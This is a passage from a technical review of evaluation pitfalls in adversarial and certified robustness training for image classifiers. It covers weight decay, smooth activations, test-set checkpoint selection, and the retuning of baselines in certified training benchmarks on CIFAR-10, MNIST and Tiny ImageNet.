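$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta L + \lambda\,\theta\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Papers usually mention λ only briefly, if at all. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compiled the settings of 21 published adversarial training methods, partly from their code. All 21 methods used CIFAR-10, but they trained for anywhere from 30 to 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images and one of three values of λ.

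To measure the effect, Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10, a wide 34-layer network, with each of the three values, using standard adversarial training.

| Weight decay | Methods using it | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 9 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 8 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

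Robust accuracy rises by 7.2 points under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack between the lowest and the highest value. Clean accuracy changes by less than 0.3 points, so a researcher who tracks only clean accuracy would not notice a bad setting.

Suppose a researcher tests a training method that has no effect, using a weight decay of 0.0005, against a published baseline that used 0.0002. On this network, the method would appear to gain 3.5 points under AutoAttack, about 17 times a typical seed spread. Running more seeds would not reveal the mistake, because every seed would show roughly the same gain.

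Weight decay also affected the results of TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that penalises the network when its predictions on clean and perturbed images differ. The original code set it to 0.0002. When Pang and colleagues changed only this value to 0.0005, the accuracy of a WRN-34-20 (a wider version of the same network) under AutoAttack rose from 50.59% to 54.39%. With the smaller WRN-34-10, five runs averaged 53.94%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Both results beat the published scores of all the newer methods in their comparison, the best of which was 53.74%. Some of those methods may still improve on TRADES, but their lead over its originally published score is not evidence that they do.

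Other settings also had large effects. Replacing the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, with Adam lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 points. Quadrupling the batch size without adjusting the learning rate lowered the WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD by 6.4 points. Increasing the learning rate gradually at the start of training, which is often recommended, made almost no difference.

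Pang and colleagues noticed that networks with low weight decay learned faster at first but began to lose robust accuracy earlier. Even when they lowered the learning rate before this decline, those networks ended up less robust. Apart from the five TRADES runs, most of their figures seem to come from single runs. They report the checkpoint with the best PGD score and describe no validation set. Neither problem could produce a gap of 5.8 points, since both affect all three weight decay values alike.

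Weight decay does not always matter this much. Gowal and colleagues tested some of the same values and found 50.72% at 0.0001 and 50.80% at 0.0005, a difference of 0.08 points. With the extra images, the difference was 1.0 point. Their networks and software differed from those of Pang and colleagues, but both groups kept the best checkpoint and first lowered the learning rate at epoch 100, so the contrast is hard to explain. Neither paper shows how sensitive another training set-up will be, so researchers have to test their own.

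### Softplus on small and large networks

Pang and colleagues also checked whether the ImageNet result for smooth functions carried over to CIFAR-10. They used the shape parameters Xie and colleagues recommended, including α = 10 for softplus. On a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, softplus scored 54.30% under 10-step PGD, compared with 53.58% for ReLU and 52.21% for GELU. The AutoAttack results suggest that the benefit depends on network size.

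| Network | Training method | ReLU | Softplus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 49.06% | 50.51% | +1.45 |
| WRN-34-10 | standard | 52.19% | 52.70% | +0.51 |
| WRN-34-20 | standard | 53.26% | 53.64% | +0.38 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 53.80% | 53.88% | +0.08 |
| WRN-34-20 | TRADES | 54.39% | 54.21% | −0.18 |

Their repeated TRADES runs had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.10 to 0.24 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.34 points. The gain on the ResNet-18 is well above that range. Chance could explain the gains on the larger networks, except perhaps the gain of 0.51 points.

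Pang and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 networks do better with functions that never give negative outputs, since ELU, CELU, SELU and tanh all scored below ReLU. But they trained these four with a weight decay of 0.00005, a tenth of ReLU's, because the usual value gave much worse results. They were right not to use one setting for every function, but two values are too few to show how well each function could do. Swish, which also gives negative outputs, came first in Gowal and colleagues' experiments.

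### A separate weight decay for each function

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, suspected that the earlier results depended on fixed training settings. They compared ReLU with Swish, softplus and GELU, and chose the weight decay for each function separately from 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. They then trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

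The functions did best with different values. With these values and a basic recipe of 100 epochs of TRADES, ReLU beat the smooth functions in most combinations of network and data set. Huang and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a more advanced recipe of 400 epochs, larger batches and a running average of the weights, and the smooth functions, especially Swish, beat ReLU. This recipe changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which helped Swish.

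They ran each experiment with several seeds (three in their main tables, where the standard deviations for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack lie between 0.04 and 0.29 points). They describe no validation set and probably chose the weight decay on the test images. This matters little for the ranking because they tried the same three values for every function, so the selection would have inflated each score by about the same amount. Of the four studies from 2020 to 2022, this one tuned the competing functions most evenly, and it gives the least support to the general claim that smooth functions are better.

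Huang and colleagues also found that smooth functions did well only when the learned scale and shift in the normalisation layers were exempt from weight decay. A normalisation layer standardises its inputs, multiplies them by the scale s and adds the shift.

A plausible reason is that shrinking s changes the shape of a smooth function. ReLU keeps its shape, because ReLU(su) = s · ReLU(u), and later layers can undo the change in size. For Swish, on the other hand,

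$$\mathrm{Swish}(su) = \frac{su}{1+e^{-su}} = s\cdot\frac{u}{1+e^{-su}}$$

The last fraction is a Swish with sharpness s, so when weight decay halves the scale, it also halves the sharpness. When s is very small, Swish is almost a straight line over the range of its inputs, and a network needs curved or bent functions to learn anything complicated. This would explain why Swish and ELU had trouble fitting even the training images in the CIFAR-10 test by Xie and colleagues. It would also mean that some of the benefit of tuning Swish's sharpness comes from undoing the effect of weight decay.

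### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, compared ReLU with ten other functions on CIFAR-10. They combined each function with three versions of the training attack and two learning-rate schedules, which gave 66 results, apparently one per combination. Most of the alternatives beat ReLU on clean or robust accuracy, but none beat it on both, and the researchers recommended ReLU as the best compromise.

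Dang and colleagues based this ranking on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack that is too weak for a reliable comparison. The Swish network of Xie and colleagues scored 48.7% under a five-step attack but 42.3% under 200 steps. A one-step attack may also favour ReLU. Xie and colleagues argue that smooth slopes help an attacker, and if so, one step does more damage to a smooth network than to an equally robust ReLU network. When they computed a one-step attack on ReLU networks using the slope of softplus instead of ReLU's own, accuracy fell by a further 4.0 points after ordinary training and 0.7 after adversarial training. Dang and colleagues' ranking could therefore change under AutoAttack.

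*Robustness as Architecture* (2025) tested smooth functions in a different kind of model that predicts how good an image looks to people. Replacing ReLU was not very effective as a defence on its own, but in some cases it helped when combined with defences that change the training. This fits the idea that smooth functions mainly improve training.

The curvature range of 4 to 10 that Yu and colleagues (2026) found best can explain some of the earlier disagreements. Softplus with α = 10 has a curvature of 2.5, GELU has a curvature of 0.8, and ReLU's is effectively infinite at its kink. Softplus is the closest of the three to the recommended range, and it beat the other two on Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18. Standard softplus (α = 1) has a curvature of only 0.25, which may be why it lost to ReLU in Gowal and colleagues' experiments. The ImageNet results don't fit this explanation, because Swish,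 with a curvature of 0.5, beat softplus with α = 10 by 3.6 points.

Yu and colleagues (2026) kept each training method's original settings. Huang and colleagues had varied the weight decay, but neither group varied it together with sharpness. If shrinking the scale makes Swish less sharp, the best curvature should depend on the weight decay, and the range from 4 to 10 may hold only for training settings like theirs.

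### One function across the studies

Most of these experiments include default Swish, which has a sharpness of 1. Compared with ReLU, its results range from more than nine points better to more than three points worse.

| Study | Network and data | Runs per function | Swish compared with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | not stated | +9.3 points |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | not stated | significantly worse |
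| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 2 (ReLU: 10) | +0.60 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 and extra images | 2 (ReLU: 10) | +1.13 |
| Huang and colleagues, basic recipe | many sizes, three data sets | several | usually worse |
| Huang and colleagues, advanced recipe | several sizes, CIFAR-10 | several | better |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | −3.29 |

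Variation between seeds can't explain a range of more than 12 points. Whether Swish helps depends on the network, the data and the training recipe, so the general claim that smooth activation functions are more robust than ReLU is wrong.

The narrower claim that softplus beats ReLU on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has held up better. Softplus led by 2.3 points in Xie and colleagues' test, by about 1.4 in Pang and colleagues' test under TRADES, and by 3.2 after Yu and colleagues (2026) tuned its sharpness. The last two results are not fully independent, because Hang Su and Jun Zhu co-wrote both papers. On larger networks, softplus gained about half a point at most in Pang and colleagues' tests, and Swish gained about a point with a long training recipe or extra data.

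On ImageNet, changing only the slopes used in training raised ReLU's robust accuracy by 3.9 points, which is good evidence that smooth activations help by giving better gradients. But that experiment used one-step attacks in training. Gowal et al., Pang et al. and Huang et al. mostly used ten steps, which would leave less for better slopes to improve, and they replaced the whole function rather than just its slope. We therefore still don't know how much of the smaller gains on CIFAR-10 comes from better gradients.

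## Choosing the checkpoint on the test set: TRADES and early stopping

Researchers who train a network for 200 epochs can save 200 checkpoints and must choose which to report. The choice hardly matters in ordinary training, where accuracy on new images usually keeps improving until the end, but in adversarial training robust accuracy tends to peak partway through and then fall by several points. TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, looked like a large advance partly because its developers stopped training near the peak, while the published figures for the standard method came from networks trained to the end.

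### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this decline robust overfitting. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a ten-step PGD attack, and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first learning-rate drop, robust error on the test images (100% minus robust accuracy) fell to 43.2%. It then rose and averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs, although robust error on the training images kept falling. Clean error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so it did not reveal the overfitting.

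The gap between the best and the last checkpoint was 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.6 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It reached 22.8 points when a published ImageNet network was trained further, though the error there varied a lot from epoch to epoch. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curves but did not stop the decline, and it made the best checkpoint worse.

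Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, give evidence that the decline comes from memorising difficult training images. They found that 60 ResNet-18 networks, even at their most robust, all misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack. They then shuffled the labels of these images and trained a new network. By the end of training, it predicted the shuffled labels for almost all of them under attack, which it could only do by memorising them. Its robust accuracy on the test images declined just as it did with the right labels, so the network seems to learn nothing useful from these images in either case.

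### TRADES against standard training

The TRADES paper reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues' original PGD-trained network had a robust error of 54.2% under a 20-step attack, so TRADES appeared to be almost 11 points better.

The TRADES paper describes 100 epochs of training with a first drop in the learning rate at epoch 75, but the released code stops after epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES for all 100 epochs, the checkpoint from just after the drop had the lowest robust error on the test images. They concluded that the reported result relied on choosing a checkpoint by its test score. The code doesn't show how the developers chose epoch 76, but they are unlikely to have found the best epoch without watching the test error.

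With a longer schedule, the robust error of TRADES rose from 44.1% at its best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. Rice and colleagues then selected the best checkpoint for standard PGD training in the same way. With the same architecture and attack, its robust error was 42.3%, lower than both the reported and the reproduced TRADES results.

They also tested both methods with their own, slightly stronger attack. (The 50.6% probably comes from this attack, because their appendix pairs it with a best result of 45.0%, not 44.1%.)

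| Training method | Robust error, best checkpoint on the test images | Robust error, average of the last five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

The choice of checkpoint changes the result by 5.6 points for TRADES and 8.2 for standard training, while the two methods differ by less than two points in either column. Comparing the best TRADES checkpoint with the last standard one would put TRADES ahead by 6.4 points, while comparing the best standard checkpoint with the last TRADES one would put standard training ahead by 7.4.

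Most of the original 11-point lead can therefore arise without the new loss function. Rice and colleagues' standard network was about 3 points better at the end of training than the 2017 network, probably because of other settings such as weight decay, and early stopping improved it by another 8.2 points. Other comparisons from the time may have the same problem. Of the 21 methods whose settings Pang and colleagues compiled, only TRADES and Rice and colleagues' version of standard training stopped training early.

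TRADES may still be useful despite this result. Rice and colleagues ran it with its original code, which used a lower weight decay than their standard training and differed in other details. Pang and colleagues estimated that these differences can change robust accuracy by about 5 points. When they used the same weight decay and the best checkpoint for both methods, TRADES was 1.6 points more robust on a WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack. Two recent papers also allow a comparison at both checkpoints: Lee and Chung's, and *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025), which proposes a method called PIAT.

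| Source | Network and attack | Lead of TRADES, best checkpoint | Lead of TRADES, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | WRN-28-10, 10-step PGD | −1.8 points | +0.8 points |
| Lee and Chung (ten seeds) | ResNet-18, 20-step PGD | +3.0 | +6.3 |
| *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | +1.7 | +5.4 |

In all three cases, TRADES does better by 2.6 to 3.7 points when models are compared at the end of training. Its loss function slows robust overfitting, which helps when training runs to the end. With early stopping, the benefit is smaller, perhaps one to three points.

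The same reasoning applies to remedies for overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images. At the end of training, these networks had robust errors of 48.8% and 49.1%, compared with 46.9% for a network that only used early stopping. Even after a search for good settings, the best checkpoints reached only 46.7% with cutout and 46.3% with mixup.

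A paper that reports the last checkpoint can also benefit from early stopping, because the number of epochs is a choice. Rice and colleagues trained a network with a single-step attack for 200 epochs and got a robust error of 53.7% at the best checkpoint and 59.8% at the last. With a different learning-rate schedule and 50 epochs, the last checkpoint reached 53.2%. They noted that this works only if one chooses the number of epochs carefully. Stopping at 76 epochs, as the TRADES code does, had the same effect as early stopping.

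### How much the test images added

One problem is that only one method had a choice of checkpoint. Another is that researchers made the choice on the test images, which can inflate the score even if every method gets the same choice.

Rice and colleagues measured the effect of choosing the checkpoint on the test set. They set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the 1,000 images. Its robust error on the test images was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images. The difference of 0.2 points is 20 of the 10,000 test images.

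This result comes from a single run, but there are good reasons to expect a small difference. On average, the gap overstates the selection bias, because selecting on 1,000 images is less precise than selecting on 10,000 and will sometimes yield a checkpoint that really is slightly worse.

A single score on 1,000 images is noisy, but that many images are enough for a paired comparison between checkpoints. In Lee and Chung's runs with standard training, 10.2% of all test images were classified correctly under attack by the best checkpoint but not by the last, and the reverse was true of 3.3%. On 1,000 images, the last checkpoint would lose about 102 and gain 33, a net loss of 69. The standard error of that net loss is about the square root of 102 + 33, or 12 images, so the decline is almost six standard errors.

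Checkpoints close to the peak are much harder to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one does little harm. The weights change only a little from one epoch to the next once the learning rate is low, so neighbouring checkpoints classify mostly the same images correctly. Suppose several of them are equally robust and any two disagree on 400 of the 10,000 test images. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 20 images, or 0.2 points. Each checkpoint's own share of the luck is 0.2/√2, or 0.14 points, and the best-of-k formula gives

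$$1.16 \times 0.14 \approx 0.16 \text{ points for 5 checkpoints}, \qquad 1.87 \times 0.14 \approx 0.26 \text{ points for 20}$$

The figure of 400 is invented, but the result is about the size of the gap that Rice and colleagues found. If researchers choose the checkpoints for two methods on the test images, much of this small boost cancels out when they compare the methods.

### Runs whose checkpoints differ widely

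This reassurance depends on neighbouring checkpoints being similar. They differed widely in Rice and colleagues' semi-supervised runs, which drew half of each training batch from a large collection of extra images labelled by another classifier. Robust error averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Over a longer stretch it varied by almost 10 points, even though the error on the training images had levelled off. The best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, and semi-supervised training was the only technique that clearly beat early stopping alone.

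Differences of several points between checkpoints are too large to come from the chance selection of test images, so a validation set could probably have found a good checkpoint too. But Rice and colleagues tested validation-based stopping only on standard training, and their 0.2-point figure is weak evidence for a run as erratic as this one. The best result also depends heavily on how many checkpoints the researcher evaluates. If five epochs vary independently with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, the best of them is on average 5 points above the mean. In the standard CIFAR-10 run, where the standard deviation over the last five epochs was 0.41, picking the best of five gains half a point. A comparison can therefore still favour the less stable method even when the researcher picks the best checkpoint for both, and a user who trains without a validation set won't get that advantage.

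Checkpoints can differ even more when training uses a single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a run in which robust accuracy under a ten-step attack on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The network still resisted the attack used in training, so the collapse did not appear in the training log. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with Pan's own loss function also collapsed until Pan added a safeguard that resets the weights to their running average when validation robustness drops.

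A validation set helps here only if the attack used on it is strong enough. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% after the collapse, so a researcher who chose checkpoints with that attack would have picked a network with almost no real robustness.

Even ten PGD steps may be too few for choosing a checkpoint. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) chose every checkpoint by its accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images. Over three runs, one method, ELLE, averaged 50.7% on the CIFAR-10 test images under that attack, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. These figures are consistent with two networks of normal robustness and one whose accuracy fell almost to zero under AutoAttack.

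### How researchers choose checkpoints now

Choosing the checkpoint on a validation set is now common, though not universal. For each of more than twenty methods, Pan and Yao held out 1,000 training images from each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 from Tiny-ImageNet, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. They ran three seeds. Pan used the same selection rule, as did *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, which adopted the benchmark's released code.

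Papers outside this benchmark follow the same principle. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) and *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) select checkpoints by robust accuracy on held-out images. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses PGD on validation images to decide when to stop training and reserves AutoAttack for the final networks. Selecting by robust accuracy also agrees with *Don't stop me now* (2026), which finds more generally that ranking saved checkpoints by the measure researchers care about usually works best.

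Some recent papers still choose the checkpoint on the test images. Lee and Chung define the best checkpoint as the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. This matters little for their search for difficult training images, which doesn't depend on a few tenths of a percentage point in accuracy. The PIAT paper chooses the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD and describes only a training set and a test set.

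*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) also selects checkpoints by 20-step PGD, arguing that this keeps the choice separate from the final AutoAttack evaluation. Using a different attack gives only limited protection against selection bias if the images stay the same. A checkpoint that happens to resist PGD on an image is more likely to resist AutoAttack on it too, so some of the luck in the PGD score carries over to the AutoAttack score.

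Papers also differ in whether they report both the best and the last checkpoint. Pan and Yao report only the selected checkpoint, so their tables don't show how far each method declines by the end of training. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* gives both for its new method but only the best for the standard methods. Comparing the best checkpoints is fair, but readers can't see how much decline the new method prevents.

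The PIAT paper reports results at both the best and the last checkpoint for every method. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, PIAT beats standard PGD training by 2.5 points at the best checkpoint and by 6.6 at the last. Its lead over the next-best method is 0.40 and 0.23 points, respectively, which is small enough that seed noise could explain it.

The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for both the last checkpoint and the one that did best on a validation set. Its new method, BETA-AT, performs about as well as PGD training and TRADES when the best checkpoints are compared, as in early stopping, and much better when the last ones are. If the thesis had reported only the last checkpoints, BETA-AT would have looked like a more robust method, but its advantage is that it does not lose robustness late in training.

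## Training for provable robustness: under-tuned rivals and settings chosen on the test set

Choosing the checkpoint on the test images adds only about 0.2 points in standard adversarial training. In certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness a computer can prove, researchers commonly use the test images to choose all the other settings as well. They have also compared new methods with the published scores of older methods that had received much less tuning. When two recent benchmarks tuned both old and new methods, some of the reported progress disappeared.

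### Proving robustness with intervals

Researchers certify an image with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted perturbation changes the network's answer. Exact proofs are extremely slow for large networks, so researchers typically allow 1,000 seconds per image and count the image as uncertified if time runs out. Networks trained with ordinary adversarial training are almost impossible to certify this way. When Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) ran a verifier on PGD-trained networks in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark for certified training, it certified none of the first ten images.

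Certified training makes the proofs easier. Its basic method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the attacker can set each anywhere between −1 and 1. The network has two ReLU units and computes a margin z, the score of the right class minus the score of a wrong one:

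$$z = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The second unit's output has the same range. IBP therefore bounds z between 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and 3. Since the lower bound is negative, IBP can't prove that the classification is always correct.

In fact it does always win. The first unit reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and the second only when x₂ = −1, so they can't both reach 2, and the true minimum of z is 1. IBP doesn't find this minimum because it treats the units as if they varied independently. If the attacker could only move the inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, each unit would output at most 1, and IBP would prove that z is at least 1.

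IBP training calculates the loss from the worst margins that the intervals allow. The true worst-case loss is at most this certified loss and at least the adversarial loss found by an attack. Minimising the certified loss favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, but it makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 on the 0–255 scale (written 2/255), Mao and colleagues measured 67.5% clean accuracy after IBP training, compared with 88.7% after PGD training and 91.3% after ordinary training. CROWN-IBP, a variant from 2020, calculates tighter bounds for the network's final outputs.

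### One parameter, many possible results

Newer methods combine the two losses. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed MTL-IBP, which takes a weighted average:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adversarial}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{certified}}$$

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is IBP. SABR, another method from 2023, has a similar parameter, which sets the size of a box. It first runs an attack to find a bad point within the permitted range, then applies IBP only to a small box around that point. A box of size zero gives adversarial training, and a box as large as the whole range gives IBP.

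The best value of α depends heavily on the task. De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. As they raised α, clean accuracy fell steadily, while certified accuracy sometimes rose and then fell. Each method can therefore produce a range of networks, some more accurate on clean images and others easier to certify. Papers usually report one network from this range, and few explain how it was chosen.

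### Retuning the older methods

Until recently, papers on certified training mostly copied the scores for rival methods from earlier papers, even when the verifiers and time limits differed. The copied scores were the best of three seeds. Mao and colleagues trained six certified training methods with the same code, seven-layer network and verifier. They tuned the settings for each method and corrected mistakes in how earlier code handled the normalisation layers.

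On MNIST, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, IBP had a published certified accuracy of 93.10%, and the best newer methods had 93.62%. After retuning, IBP reached 93.80% and the best newer method, TAPS, reached 93.95%. Mao and colleagues compared the certified errors, which are 100% minus these figures:

$$\frac{6.90}{6.38}-1 = 8.15\%, \qquad \frac{6.20}{6.05}-1 = 2.48\%$$

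They call this the relative reduction in certified error, but they divide the difference by the newer method's error rather than IBP's. As a share of IBP's error, the reduction fell from 7.5% to 2.4%.

The advantage shrank because IBP improved by 0.70 points, more than the newer methods' earlier lead of 0.52 points. With its published settings, IBP scored 93.18% in the new code, and tuning added 0.62 of the 0.70 points. Mao and colleagues caution that the effects of the code and the tuning can't be fully separated, because their corrections to the code also made new settings possible.

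The remaining lead of 0.15 points is 15 of the 10,000 test images, and chance could easily produce it. Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six networks certified each image. All six certified 9,180 images, and 452 were certified by none. Based on the full counts, a pair of these networks disagrees on about 163 images on average, so the standard error of the difference between them is about 13 images. Over three seeds, the lead of TAPS averaged 0.08 points.

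On CIFAR-10, the result depends on the size of the perturbation.

| Certified accuracy | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, published | 93.10% | 52.85% | 34.97% |
| Best newer method, published | 93.62% | 63.24% | 35.44% |
| Lead, published | 0.52 points | 10.39 points | 0.47 points |
| IBP, retuned | 93.80% | 55.99% | 35.28% |
| Best newer method, retuned | 93.95% | 64.41% | 35.41% |
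| Lead, retuned | 0.15 points | 8.42 points | 0.13 points |
| Lead, mean of three seeds | 0.08 points | 8.68 points | 0.24 points |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP kept a lead of more than eight points, far more than differences between seeds or selection on the test set could produce. At 8/255, its lead in certified accuracy almost vanished, but its accuracy on unaltered images was still much higher, at 54.3% against IBP's 48.5%. A paper that reported only certified accuracy would not show this advantage.

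Poor settings can even reverse a ranking. Mao and colleagues also trained a smaller, five-layer network, apparently on the same MNIST task, using settings tuned for the larger one. MTL-IBP led IBP by almost ten points in certified accuracy (91.45% to 81.81%) with the code and settings of De Palma and colleagues, but trailed it by 0.4 points (92.49% to 92.88%) with those of Mao and colleagues.

### Comparing fronts instead of single networks

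Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as secondary, which makes some of their results hard to compare with earlier ones. At 2/255, for example, they raised CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy from 53.97% to 57.11%, but its clean accuracy fell from 71.52% to 67.60%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a user values each kind of accuracy.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) avoided this choice by comparing Pareto fronts. A network belongs to a method's front if no other network found with that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If every point on one method's front lies below some point on another's, the first method is worse whatever the user prefers. If the fronts cross, each method is better for some users.

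To find the fronts, they ran 300 trials for each method and benchmark, in three searches of 100. Each trial trained one network with new settings. The search used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. It varied about a dozen settings at once, including the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of each training phase. They scored every trial with a fast but less thorough verifier and ran the slow one only on networks from the resulting fronts.

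The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last column gives the network that Kaulen and colleagues chose from each front to compare with the previous benchmark.

| Method | Published | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85% | 67.49 / 55.99% | 69.18 / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97% | 67.60 / 57.11% | 76.33 / 60.94% |
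| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84% | 77.86 / 63.61% | 80.15 / 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24% | 78.82 / 64.41% | 79.87 / 64.54% |

CROWN-IBP improved the most, by 3.8 points in certified accuracy and 8.7 in clean accuracy over the previous benchmark. MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy fell from 9.3 points in the published results to 7.3 and then to 3.6. Plain IBP gained only in clean accuracy, so the newer methods kept most of their advantage over it.

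CROWN-IBP's improvement is too large to come from lucky seeds alone. Mao and colleagues measured a seed spread of 0.58 points for this method over three runs. Even if all 300 trials had used equally good settings, the best would on average be 2.9 times this spread, or 1.7 points, above the mean. A difference in code is also an unlikely cause, because the published settings reproduced the published 53.97% in Kaulen and colleagues' code. But Kaulen and colleagues left out a shortcut that saves computation, because CROWN-IBP did better without it on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues had used the shortcut, so part of the gain over their result may come from leaving it out and not from the search.

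At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP did better where clean accuracy was high, and SABR and MTL-IBP did better where certified accuracy was high, but the differences were modest. MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy was 35.74% and IBP's was 35.35%, so six years of new methods had added very little at this perturbation size.

### Good settings outside the search range

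The two benchmarks also show that a systematic search can leave a method under-tuned if the search range is too narrow. IBP and CROWN-IBP can mix ordinary loss on clean images into training. Mao and colleagues tried weights of up to 0.3 for this clean loss and ended up using none for CROWN-IBP at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues allowed any weight between 0 and 1, and their best-certified CROWN-IBP network ended training with a weight of at least 0.6, which is at least twice the earlier maximum.

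SABR had the same problem on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, with perturbations of up to 1/255. Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published size for SABR's box, and the only alternatives they considered were larger. Their final box was 0.4 times as wide as the permitted range, and SABR's certified accuracy was 20.96%, 6.8 points behind MTL-IBP. In their own search, Kaulen and colleagues chose boxes about 0.001 to 0.002 times as wide. SABR then reached 28.86%, 1.8 points behind MTL-IBP, with slightly better clean accuracy. Other settings changed too, but the box size controls how much of the training is adversarial, so it probably explains much of the improvement.

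De Palma and colleagues had seen signs of this earlier. Their main comparison on Tiny ImageNet used SABR's published results, which were far below MTL-IBP's. When they tuned SABR themselves, in an appendix, it performed about as well as their own methods. They concluded that being able to move smoothly between the two losses mattered more than the exact formula.

### Settings chosen on the test images

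All these searches tuned on the evaluation data, which can inflate their scores. De Palma and colleagues say they did so for their main results to match what seemed to be standard practice. Kaulen and colleagues call the practice "clearly problematic" but followed it to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. Each method had the same number of trials, so much of the inflation should cancel when the methods' fronts are compared with each other, but not in the absolute scores or in comparisons with papers that tried fewer settings.

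To measure the inflation, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the searches on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training images set aside as a validation set. They chose settings on these images and tested the resulting fronts on the test set. At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set were better everywhere for all four methods, and at 8/255 they were better almost everywhere. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance.

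The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is unclear. The paper presents the comparison as plots and doesn't state an average gap. One front can lie entirely below another even if the gap is only a few tenths of a point.

Some gap is inevitable, because the front tuned on the test set consists of the trials that happened to score highest on those images. Suppose each part of that front is the best of 10 to 30 of the 300 trials, and the spread across seeds is 0.3 points, which is typical of Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. By the best-of-k formula, choosing the highest score would then inflate the result by about 0.5 to 0.6 points.

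Part of the gap may come from a difference in the amount of training data rather than from selection. Kaulen and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the chosen networks on all 50,000 training images. If they didn't, the networks in the validation experiment were trained on only 40,000 images, while those tuned on the test set were trained on all 50,000.

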